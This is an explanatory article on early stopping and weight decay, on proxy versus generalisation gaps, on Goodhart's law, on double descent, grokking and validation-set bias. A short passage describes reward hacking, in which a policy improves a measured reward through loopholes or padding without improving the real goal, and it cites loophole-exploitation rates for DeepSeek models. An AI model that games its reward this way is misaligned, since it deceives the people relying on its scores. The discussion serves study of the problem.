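# Early stopping and regularisation against overfitting to a proxy, and their limits when the proxy is flawed

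## What is a proxy, and how does overfitting it differ from its being wrong?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that score well on some measure. Early stopping ends that search before the score has gone as high as it can. Regularisation is a broader term that covers any restriction on how closely or how far a model may follow its training objective. Engineers use both mainly to reduce overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but worse on new examples of the same kind.

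A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the true goal, which is what a model's makers want, whether or not they can measure it. The two are rarely the same. People who build a tutoring program, for example, want pupils to learn, but they can only train it on something measurable, such as a test score. A high proxy score can mislead because the model did well on a small sample by chance. It can also mislead because the proxy rewards the wrong thing, however large the sample. Early stopping and regularisation address the first problem, but it is much less obvious whether they help with the second.

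### A grader that favours length

In a constructed example, a company wants a language model that writes good essays, meaning essays that an experienced examiner would grade highly. Examiners are slow and expensive, so the company trains the model on marks from a grading program, which scores any essay out of 100 in a second. The program's marks track quality fairly well, but nobody at the company has noticed that it also adds 3 points for every hundred words beyond the first 500.

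The examiners' grade is the true goal here, and the program's mark is the proxy. The training sample is 100 essay questions, and the company adjusts the model until its essays on them earn high marks from the program. It then gives the model fresh questions from the same source that were not used in training, and both the program and the examiners grade those essays. The program gives an average of 92 on the training questions and 85 on the fresh ones, while the examiners give the fresh essays an average of 70.

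So the model is 22 points worse than its training score suggests, and those 22 points split exactly:

training score − true score = (training score − fresh score) + (fresh score − true score)

92 − 70 = (92 − 85) + (85 − 70) = 7 + 15

The 7 points are the generalisation gap and the 15 points are the proxy gap. The split holds for any numbers at all, because the fresh score cancels. (Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap for a single answer and with the opposite sign, truth minus proxy.)

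More training questions shrink the generalisation gap. Suppose one fixed model's marks vary between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. Its average over 100 questions will typically be off by about 1 point, and its average over 10,000 by about 0.1, because the error falls with the square root of the number of questions. Training increases the error because it compares many parameter settings and keeps those with the highest averages, which are disproportionately the ones that scored well by luck, so a 1-point error can grow into a 7-point gap. But for a model of a given size, this effect also shrinks as the number of questions grows.

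The proxy gap would stay the same even if the company collected 10,000 questions and ran the same grading program on all of them. The model's essays run to about 1,000 words, which is 500 over the threshold, so at 3 points per extra 100 words, the error would still be about 15 points on every question.

This is the difference between random error, which averages out as data grow, and systematic error, which keeps its direction however much data there is. Overfitting in the usual sense concerns random error. IEEE's reference page *Overfitting* describes a model that reproduces its training data closely but does poorly on new data "drawn from the same distribution". *What is overfitting* (2021) finds several competing definitions, including one on which a model overfits whenever a simpler model would generalise better. The most widely accepted definition is the gap between scores on training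 data and fresh data, and it is the one that fits the arithmetic above.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on *which* data grow. Suppose the grading program learned from 1,000 essays that humans had marked, and it learned to favour length because the long essays in that batch happened to be good. Training it on another 100,000 marked essays would correct the error. But once the company freezes the program and trains a writer against it, no number of extra essay questions will average the error away. If the human markers favoured length themselves, even the extra marked essays would only reinforce the error.

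### Do real graders behave like this?

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which older scoring systems gave higher marks to essays with duplicated text. The newer system it tested, which uses a language model, generally marked duplicated text down and was robust to meaningless padding. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human essay scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length, against a median of 0.42 for the language models. This correlation isn't itself an error, since longer essays may be better. The constructed grader therefore shows a plausible kind of failure, but it doesn't represent every current system.

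The form of a systematic error also matters. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) attributes the systematic bias it measured mostly to strictness, a fairly uniform offset, and much less to length. Such an offset hurts a student who needs a pass, but it would be nearly harmless in training. A grader that took exactly 10 points off every essay would still rank the essays correctly, and a model trained on its scores would learn the same things. Wang and colleagues accordingly count a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true goal's *ordering* of outputs. A proxy gap is dangerous when it widens with something the model can change, such as length. If the essay model goes from 1,000 words to 1,500, the gap grows from 15 points to 30.

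Agreement among graders does not rule out such an error either. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated ratings with a built-in preference for length. Relative to human scores, the machine scores rose by 0.23 scale points for each standard deviation of extra length. The first five steps of the paper's own checking procedure missed this bias, and only the sixth, which regressed the difference between machine and human scores on length, detected it.

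### Some vocabulary

Most modern models learn by gradient training. At each step, the training program calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change the score, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve it. A run repeats this many thousands of times, so "stopping early" can literally mean going back to an earlier version of the model, if someone saved it.

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its outputs. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that outputs with high scores, or rewards, become more probable.

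A reward model predicts human judgements. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Engineers then use that score as the reward when they train a policy, which makes it a proxy in the same sense as the essay grader.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts in it, without improving the intended outcome. An essay-writing model that pads its essays is a mild case. The survey cites a tool-use benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. It treats this comparison as only suggestive because both models belong to the same family.

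### Goodhart's law

People worried about proxies long before language models existed. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's wording leaves open whether the goal merely stops improving when the measure becomes useless, or gets worse. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, reserves the name "strong version" for cases where optimisation leaves the goal worse off than no optimisation would have. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use "strong" more loosely, for any case where pushing the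 measure further harms the goal. Suppose the examiners would have given the essay model 60 before training and 74 at its best, and now give it 70. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this strong Goodhart, but Sohl-Dickstein would do so only if the score fell below 60.

*Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post, uses trade-offs to explain how optimising a decent proxy can make the true goal worse. Its example is the old story of the Soviet nail factory whose managers had to meet a target for the number of nails and so made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. A reader's comment below the post gives the clearest example. Suppose a product has two qualities, x and y, and limited resources mean that x² + y² can't exceed 2. The goal is to maximise x + y, but only x can be measured. Someone who starts at x = y = 0.5 and pushes x as far as it will go ends at x = 1.41 and y = 0, which raises the total from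 1 to 1.41. Someone who starts at the best possible point, x = y = 1, ends at the same place, but their total falls from 2 to 1.41. On this account, optimising a decent proxy does harm mostly in systems that were already good.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Their names are still used, and the essay grader can illustrate most of them.

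Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. If the mark equals quality plus a random error, the essay with the highest mark probably had a lucky error as well as high quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed: the expected advantage in quality is the advantage in marks times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). With standard deviations of 10 for quality and 5 for error, that factor is 100/125, or 0.8. An essay 20 points above average on the proxy is then on average 16 points above average in true quality, and one 30 points above is on average 24 above. The mark overstates the best essay's advantage, but choosing the highest mark is still right. That is a fair reason to side with *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which denies that the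 regressional variant is Goodhart's law at all.

This reassurance depends on enormous errors being vanishingly rare, however. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the error follows a power law, which makes enormous errors more likely, and has a thicker tail than the goal, then the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the very top scorers. Their rule of thumb is that in such cases, selecting a group smaller than the top 14% may be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

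Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns that longer is always better, and this fails for answers far longer than any it has seen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward in their experiments on language models to extremal Goodhart.

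In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated in the data, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Length is again an example, this time with informativeness as a common cause of length and quality, since a writer with more to say writes more and writes better. Padding makes a text longer without making it more informative, so it does not improve quality.

Adversarial Goodhart needs another party with its own aims. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

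### Is overfitting the same thing?

Sohl-Dickstein argues that overfitting in machine learning is an instance of Goodhart's law, and that its remedies may therefore transfer to institutions. As an analogue of penalties on large parameters, he proposes court fees that rise steeply with the number of lawsuits an organisation files. His analogue of early stopping is a halt to trading when volatility passes a threshold. He also gives analogues for injecting noise and for making models smaller or much larger. He acknowledges that some of these are facile, and the first remedy he lists is a better proxy, so it would be unfair to read his essay as a claim that restraint is enough.

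The weak point in Sohl-Dickstein's description of overfitting is its set-up, where the goal is accuracy on a test set. Researchers can measure something very close to that during training by using held-out data, and they stop when it starts to get worse. In the terms of the essay company example, they are watching the fresh score. That works well if the fresh score is the goal, so that the proxy gap is zero. But school examinations and publication counts, which are on Sohl-Dickstein's list of proxies, come with no such measure of the goal. If the essay company watched fresh marks from the same grading program, it would see a reassuring 85 despite the proxy gap.

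Gao and colleagues make the narrower claim that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is a score on a finite set of samples. When the proxy gap is zero, the whole difference between training score and true score is the generalisation gap. But not every case of Goodhart's law is overfitting, since a model that scores the same on training and fresh samples can still have a true score 15 points lower. They also note that their experiments leave out the mismatch between the labels people give and what those people intend. An examiner's grade can likewise differ from an essay's real worth, and the sum can include another term for that difference.

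Critics of the analogy between overfitting and Goodhart's law say that the law covers too much else. It includes cases where people learn how they are graded and change their behaviour in response, which a training sample can't do. In the discussion under *Constructing Goodhart*, a reader proposes ordinary overfitting as a good example of the law. The reply is that it does fit, but that most of the usual cures for overfitting don't generalise to problems in, for instance, management.

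Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, offer a test of that answer. In their model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it, and people then make an effort to alter their own data to get better predictions. Suppose an essay-grading formula gives 3 points per hundred words, and adding 100*a* words of padding takes effort equivalent to *a*²/2 points. The student's net gain is 3*a* − *a*²/2, which is largest at *a* = 3, so the mark rises by 9 points that the essay hasn't earned. Fresh essays from before publication would show no trace of this, because the proxy gap opens afterwards, when students change their essays and the grader stays the same.

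A penalty on large coefficients would tend to shrink the coefficient on length. If it falls from 3 to 1.5, the student pads by 150 words instead of 300, and the unearned gain falls from 9 points to 2.25. A standard remedy for overfitting has then cut an adversarial proxy gap by three quarters, so the critics are wrong if they mean that such remedies never transfer. But the gain reaches zero only when the formula ignores length altogether, which also discards any real information about quality that length provides. And a statistician who tunes the penalty in the usual way, for the best predictions on honest data, doesn't count the smaller unearned gain as a benefit of a stronger penalty. Hennessy and Goodhart's exact correction instead keeps the coefficients and subtracts the expected 9 points from everyone's mark, which requires knowing how much effort padding takes.

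## How do early stopping and weight decay reduce overfitting?

This section assumes that the proxy is accurate, so the generalisation gap is the only problem. Early stopping reduces the gap by keeping the parameters closer to their starting values than the training data alone would put them, and weight decay does so by keeping them closer to zero. The reason is easy to derive in simple models, where the parameters that a small sample gives the least information about are also the ones that training fits last.

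### Stopping on a validation set

Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, sets out the basic procedure, which needs a validation set, meaning data withheld from training:

1. Split the available data into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one.
2. Train on the training set only. Every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), measure the error on the validation set.
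3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than it was at the previous check.
4. Go back to the parameters from that previous check.

Real validation error curves are too bumpy for step 3. One of Prechelt's curves, from a small network trained on a glass dataset, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, with the lowest at epoch 205. Stopping at epoch 45, just after the first deep minimum, would have saved most of the training time and left validation error only 1.1% higher than at the lowest minimum, but nobody could have known that at the time.

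Validation error can rise briefly and then fall again, so early stopping usually waits before ending training. Deeplearning4j's *early stopping* page, which documents a machine-learning library, defines "patience" as the number of epochs in a row that training may continue without improving on the best validation score. Suppose the validation errors over ten epochs are 0.40, 0.31, 0.28, 0.29, 0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.33. A rule that stops at the first rise in error ends training at epoch 4 and returns the model from epoch 3, with an error of 0.28. With a patience of 5, training continues to epoch 10, and the program returns the model it saved at epoch 5, with an error of 0.27. To do this, the program only has to store one extra copy of the parameters.

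Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs. Some stopped training when the validation error exceeded its lowest value so far by a set percentage, and others when it had risen at several checks in succession. Slower rules gave models with about 4% less error on average, but took about four times as long. In about a fifth of the runs, even the slowest rule missed the best result that any of the rules found. The networks were tiny by present standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

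Holding out a validation set also leaves less data for training. Prechelt suggests using it to find a reasonable stopping time, then retraining from scratch on all the data, including the validation set. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed that when data are plentiful, early stopping improves generalisation only slightly, even if the best stopping time is known. Their result applies to a class of networks that can represent the true relationship in the data.

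### Weight decay and AdamW

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. If θ is a parameter, α the learning rate (the size of the steps) and λ the rate of decay, the update is

new θ = (1 − λ)θ − α × gradient

With weight decay, a parameter shrinks exponentially towards zero when the training loss no longer depends on it, so it stays large only if a gradient from the training loss keeps counteracting the decay.

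Another method adds an L2 penalty of (λ′/2)θ² to the training error for each parameter θ. The penalty's gradient is λ′θ, so an ordinary gradient step with learning rate α subtracts an extra αλ′θ. This is the same as weight decay at rate λ if λ′ = λ/α, so many people use the two names interchangeably. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the equivalence fails for Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

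Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. If the penalty is part of the gradient, Adam divides the penalty too. Take two parameters that both equal 1, one with gradients of typical size 10 and the other with gradients of typical size 0.1, and let λ′ be 0.001. The penalty contributes 0.001 to both gradients. After Adam's division, the penalty term is 0.0001 for the first parameter and roughly 0.01 for the second, an unintended hundredfold difference.

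Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, takes the shrinkage out of the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form that engineers now commonly use:

new θ = θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The guide's typical value of λ for language models is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay removes 0.01% of every parameter at each step, so a parameter whose gradient stayed at zero would keep about 37% of its value after 10,000 steps.

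On image-recognition datasets, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with an L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that longer training runs work best with a lower rate of decay, which makes sense because the shrinkage accumulates.

### Why the two remedies nearly coincide

Least squares, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared errors, can be solved exactly. Suppose the formula has one coefficient *b*, and *b̂* is the value that fits the training data best. Up to a constant, the training error is ½*s*(*b* − *b̂*)², where *s* is the curvature. The larger *s* is, the more sharply the error rises as *b* moves away from *b̂*. With several features, rotating the coordinates gives each direction its own curvature and makes it independent of the others.

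Gradient descent with step size η moves *b* by η*s*(*b̂* − *b*) at each step, so the remaining distance to *b̂* shrinks by a factor of 1 − η*s*. After *k* small steps from zero, that distance is about exp(−*sT*) of the original, where *T* = η*k* is the total training time. Hence

early stopping: *b* = (1 − exp(−*sT*)) *b̂*

With an L2 penalty instead, training runs to the end but minimises ½*s*(*b* − *b̂*)² + ½*ab*². Setting the derivative *s*(*b* − *b̂*) + *ab* to zero gives

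L2 penalty: *b* = *s*/(*s* + *a*) × *b̂*

Both formulas keep nearly all of the full solution where curvature is high and very little where it is low. They roughly match when *a* = 1/*T*, so training for longer is like using a weaker penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that with this matching, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of the penalised ones, for any features and stopping time. When both methods are tuned optimally and their errors are averaged over possible true coefficients, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. The penalty is therefore slightly better, but a single early-stopping run approximates the solutions for a whole range of penalty strengths.

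To see what this does to noise, suppose 100 essays have marks with a noise variance of 1, and a formula predicts the marks from two features. One varies a lot between essays and has *s* = 1. The other hardly varies and has *s* = 0.01. In least squares, *s* is the feature's average squared value, and the noise variance of a fitted coefficient is the noise variance of the marks divided by *ns*, where *n* is the number of examples. A feature that hardly varies gives very little leverage on its own coefficient. With *T* = 10 and *a* = 0.1, the numbers are:

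| | Fast direction (*s* = 1) | Slow direction (*s* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction kept by early stopping | 0.99995 | 0.095 |
| Fraction kept by the L2 penalty | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Noise variance, full fit | 0.01 | 1 |
| Noise variance, early stopping | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Noise variance, L2 penalty | 0.008 | 0.008 |

About 99% of the noise in the full fit is in the slow direction. Early stopping and weight decay remove nearly all of it, because keeping only a fraction of the fit in that direction multiplies the noise variance by the square of that fraction.

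### Trading variance for bias

They shrink the signal in the slow direction by the same fraction, of course. Statisticians call the resulting error bias: the difference between the true coefficient and the average of the coefficients one would fit on many different samples. Variance is how much those fitted coefficients scatter around their average. (This bias comes from holding the model back, and would arise even if the labels contained no systematic error.)

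Whether early stopping reduces the expected error depends on the true slow coefficient. Fitting both coefficients fully gives an expected squared error of 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. If the true slow coefficient is 0.5, stopping at *T* = 10 gives a squared bias of 0.20 and a total error of 0.22. If it is 2, the squared bias is 3.27 and the total error is 3.29, more than three times the error of the full fit. The two methods have equal error when the true slow coefficient is about 1.1.

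But *T* = 10 was an arbitrary choice. Minimising the same expression over *T* gives a best stopping time of about 22 and a total error of 0.21 when the slow coefficient is 0.5, and about 161 and 0.81 when it is 2. Stopping at the best time therefore helps in both cases, but that time depends on the unknown coefficient, so engineers use a validation set to estimate when to stop.

Prediction errors differ less between directions than coefficient errors do, because a wrong coefficient on a feature that hardly varies has little effect on predictions. If new essays resemble the training essays, each direction's contribution to the prediction error is its coefficient error multiplied by its *s*. In the full fit, each direction contributes 0.01, for a total of 0.02. If the true slow coefficient is 0.5, stopping at *T* = 10 reduces the total to 0.012. This gain is still useful, but it is much smaller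 than the reduction in coefficient error.

### When longer training repairs overfitting

Validation error can fall, rise and then fall again during training, as Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Small models improved with training. For medium-sized models, just large enough to fit the training set, test error fell and then rose, which is the standard pattern. For large models it fell, rose around the time they began to fit every label, and then fell again. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final error was lower than the first minimum. Early stopping with ordinary patience would have ended those runs while the error was rising and returned the worse model.

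Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of model sizes, those barely able to fit their training data. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same phenomenon, which they explain with the least-squares model above. Each direction has its own U-shaped error curve, in which bias falls and variance rises, and directions with different curvatures reach their minima at different times. The sum of two such curves can fall, rise and fall again.

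In one numerical example, two features contribute equally to the label, but gradient descent fits one about 44 times as fast as the other. The model fits the noise in the fast feature before it learns much of the signal in the slow one. Raising the step size for the slow feature makes the errors from both features reach their minima at the same time. The second descent then disappears, and the error at the best stopping time falls. Heckel and Yilmaz similarly eliminated double descent in two standard image networks by changing the step sizes of different layers.

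This makes double descent look more like a result of mismatched learning speeds than a reason not to stop early. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that it appears only when the share of wrong labels exceeds a critical threshold. A patience rule is therefore probably reliable when labels are fairly clean, but if they are very noisy, it is worth training well past the first minimum at least once to see whether the error falls again.

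### Grokking

In a more extreme case, validation accuracy doesn't improve until long after the model has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 97 hours, and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after about a million. Any reasonable patience setting would have ended that run before the network could generalise beyond the half of the table it had memorised.

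That run used no weight decay. In other experiments in the same paper, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise with weight decay as with most of the alternatives. So early stopping and weight decay can have opposite effects here, even though they have nearly the same effect in least squares when the weights start at zero.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking can occur even in linear regression with weight decay, and the formulas above show how. If there are more features than examples, some directions have zero curvature because the training examples don't vary along them. If a coefficient in such a direction starts at a random value, the training data don't affect it, so it worsens predictions on fresh examples without changing the training error. Only weight decay shrinks it, by a factor of exp(−*aT*). With *a* = 0.1 the coefficient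 halves every 7 units of training time, and with *a* = 0.001 it halves every 693. The paper accordingly shows that the delay can be made as long as one likes by choosing a small enough weight decay.

Stronger weight decay helps only up to a point. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested eight strengths of weight decay on arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs each. No run generalised at 0.01 or below. At 0.1 all ten runs generalised, after about 12,700 steps on average, and at 1.0 they did so after about 2,100. Only three runs generalised at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. The paper's theory predicts a delay inversely proportional to weight decay, but the measured speed-up from 0.1 to 1.0 was sixfold rather than tenfold, so the theory captures the trend but not the whole delay.

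Weight decay is not essential either, as the original million-step run suggested. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model with one small-scale feature that determines the label exactly and hundreds of irrelevant features with a larger scale. Gradient descent fits the irrelevant features quickly and the useful one slowly, which is enough to delay generalisation without any weight decay. When the useful feature's scale was very small, a weight decay of only 0.001 kept the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy. When the scale was ten times larger, the same weight decay did not prevent this. This is another example of the bias-variance trade-off described earlier, because the penalty most strongly suppresses what the model learns slowly, which here was the only useful feature.

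Power and colleagues saw long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation at all. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed close together, so their result is not a reason to distrust every validation curve. There is some evidence of a milder version in language models. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found delayed generalisation for all five grammatical phenomena they studied.

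### Overfitting that does no harm

Sometimes neither early stopping nor weight decay is needed. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when a linear model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict almost as well as the best possible one. They studied the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest coefficients. It predicts well if the data vary mostly along a few directions and only slightly along many others, far more than there are examples. The model can then spread the noise across these many directions, where new examples vary too little for it to affect predictions much.

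Their bound makes "a great many" more precise. Up to a constant factor, the noise adds its variance times (*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*) to the prediction error, where *n* is the number of examples, *k* is the number of important directions and *R* is roughly the number of unimportant ones, if these have similar variances. With 100 examples, 2 important directions and 10,000 unimportant ones, the sum in brackets is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. With only 200 unimportant directions it would be 0.52, and a model that fit the training data perfectly would predict poorly. The total variance in the unimportant directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the model will lose too much of the signal.

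*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares such a perfect fit with the best-tuned penalty and finds that the penalty gives almost no benefit under such conditions. These results are about linear models, so they don't establish that any particular neural network overfits harmlessly, but they do explain why zero training error isn't in itself evidence of a problem.

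### Language models and repeated text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most models go through this text only about once. Overfitting is then seldom a concern, because each batch is new to the model and the error measured before the update is an error on fresh data.

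Strong weight decay is a handicap in this setting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of language models with a weight decay of either 0.1, the standard value, or 1.0. When the models saw each text once, the stronger setting gave worse predictions at every computing budget, because it added bias when there was little variance to remove.

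However, single-pass training needs a steady supply of new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. Developers who run short of good text can repeat it, but overfitting then returns.

Kim and colleagues studied overfitting by training models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a model with 300 million parameters got worse when trained for too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the standard value, for the two largest.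 With these values, larger models consistently did better.

The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, was 3.75 for the best standard recipe. For the tuned recipe, Kim and colleagues extrapolated a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. These losses are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 43 and 31 tokens, respectively, at every step. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the tuned one. The figure is still 2.09 without any extrapolation, for the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained.

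Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models did better still, with an extrapolated loss of 3.17. The average worked best when each model was trained for about twice as many epochs and with half as much weight decay as a model used alone, so each was more overfitted. Averaging cancels much of the variance between models, so less weight decay is needed.

Lovelace and colleagues measured the cost of repetition more directly. In the simplest version of their formula, repeating text adds a penalty to the loss equal to

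*P* × (number of extra epochs) × (number of parameters) / (number of unique tokens)

where *P* is a constant that they estimated from the training runs. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced *P* by about 70%. As a result, strong weight decay loses when computing is scarce and wins when text is scarce. With 250 million unique tokens, their formula puts the crossover at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At about three times that budget, they trained the configuration that the formula recommended for each setting. Strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the standard value. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens in the comparison above, so lower is better.)

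When language models are trained on repeated text, early stopping is mostly a decision about how many epochs to plan for. Given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, an older formula that treats repeated text as new recommends training a model of 700 million parameters for ten epochs. Lovelace and colleagues' formula recommends training a model of 2.2 billion parameters for three. They trained both, and the larger model had a lower perplexity, 17.7 against 20.4. Most of their runs used models of at most a billion parameters and no more than 16 epochs, and they say they can't confirm that the same exponents hold for the largest models in use. Their formula also leaves out double descent.

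Heavy weight decay seems to be needed only when training from scratch on scarce text. Extra weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% to 35.8%.

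## What can a validation set reveal, and what does it miss?

Engineers choose the stopping time and the strength of weight decay by comparing scores on a validation set. This works well against the generalisation gap if the validation set is large and nobody tailors models to it. It does not reduce the proxy gap, because the same proxy produces the validation scores.

### Why the best validation score is too high

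Besides the training and validation sets, engineers usually set aside a test set. They leave it untouched until the end, when they use it to estimate how well the chosen model will do on fresh data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping it in a "vault" until then.

The third set is necessary because choosing the highest validation score favours models that scored well by chance. Suppose 1,000 models would each classify exactly 80% of fresh examples correctly, and the validation set has 10,000 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 1,000 scores will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above 80%, or 81.3%. The model with that score would get about 80% on a test set.

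A simple bound limits how large such errors can be. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the validation accuracy differs from the accuracy on fresh data by *t* or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²), where *n* is the number of validation examples. For *k* models, the probability that at least one of them is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting 2*k* exp(−2*nt*²) equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *t* gives

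*t* = √( ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

With probability 1 − *d*, all *k* validation accuracies lie within *t* of their values on fresh data. For 10,000 examples, 1,000 models and *d* = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) = 10.6, and *t* is √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. The model with the best validation score can therefore be at most 4.6 points worse on fresh data than the best of the 1,000 models, because its own score may be 2.3 points too high and the best model's score 2.3 points too low.

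The number of models has little effect on the margin because it appears only inside a logarithm. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million. The number of examples matters much more. With 100 examples, the margin for 1,000 models is 23 points.

Ordinary early stopping meets the bound's conditions because the validation data don't influence the course of training. The 100 saved versions from one run therefore count as 100 models fixed in advance. Ten runs, each with a different preset rate of weight decay and 100 saved versions, give the 1,000 models in the example.

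A search over training settings can end with a worse model than one it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no sign of this in about 60% of the searches it examined. The problem was much smaller when each validation score was averaged over 25 splits of the data (five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times) than when it came from a single split.

### Choosing models after seeing the scores

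In practice, people look at some validation scores before deciding what to try next, so the list of models is not fixed in advance and the bound no longer applies. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this danger on data that was pure noise.

The experiment used 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two equally likely classes. Half the examples were for training and half formed a holdout (validation) set. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. From these, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, multiplied each by the sign of its correlation, and predicted the label from their sum. No method can be expected to exceed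 50% accuracy on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set.

The 63% is easy to reproduce. In any given half of the data, about 32% of useless attributes have a correlation with the label more than one standard deviation from zero. About 10% do so in both halves, and half of those have matching signs, which leaves roughly 500 of the 10,000. The standard deviation of a correlation over 10,000 examples is 0.01, and correlations beyond one standard deviation have an average size of about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. On a holdout example, the total of the 500 attributes therefore favours the correct label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. If the total is normally distributed, it favours the correct label 63% of the time. The bound for 10,001 models fixed in advance would have allowed an error of 2.5 points, but the actual error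 was 13 points.

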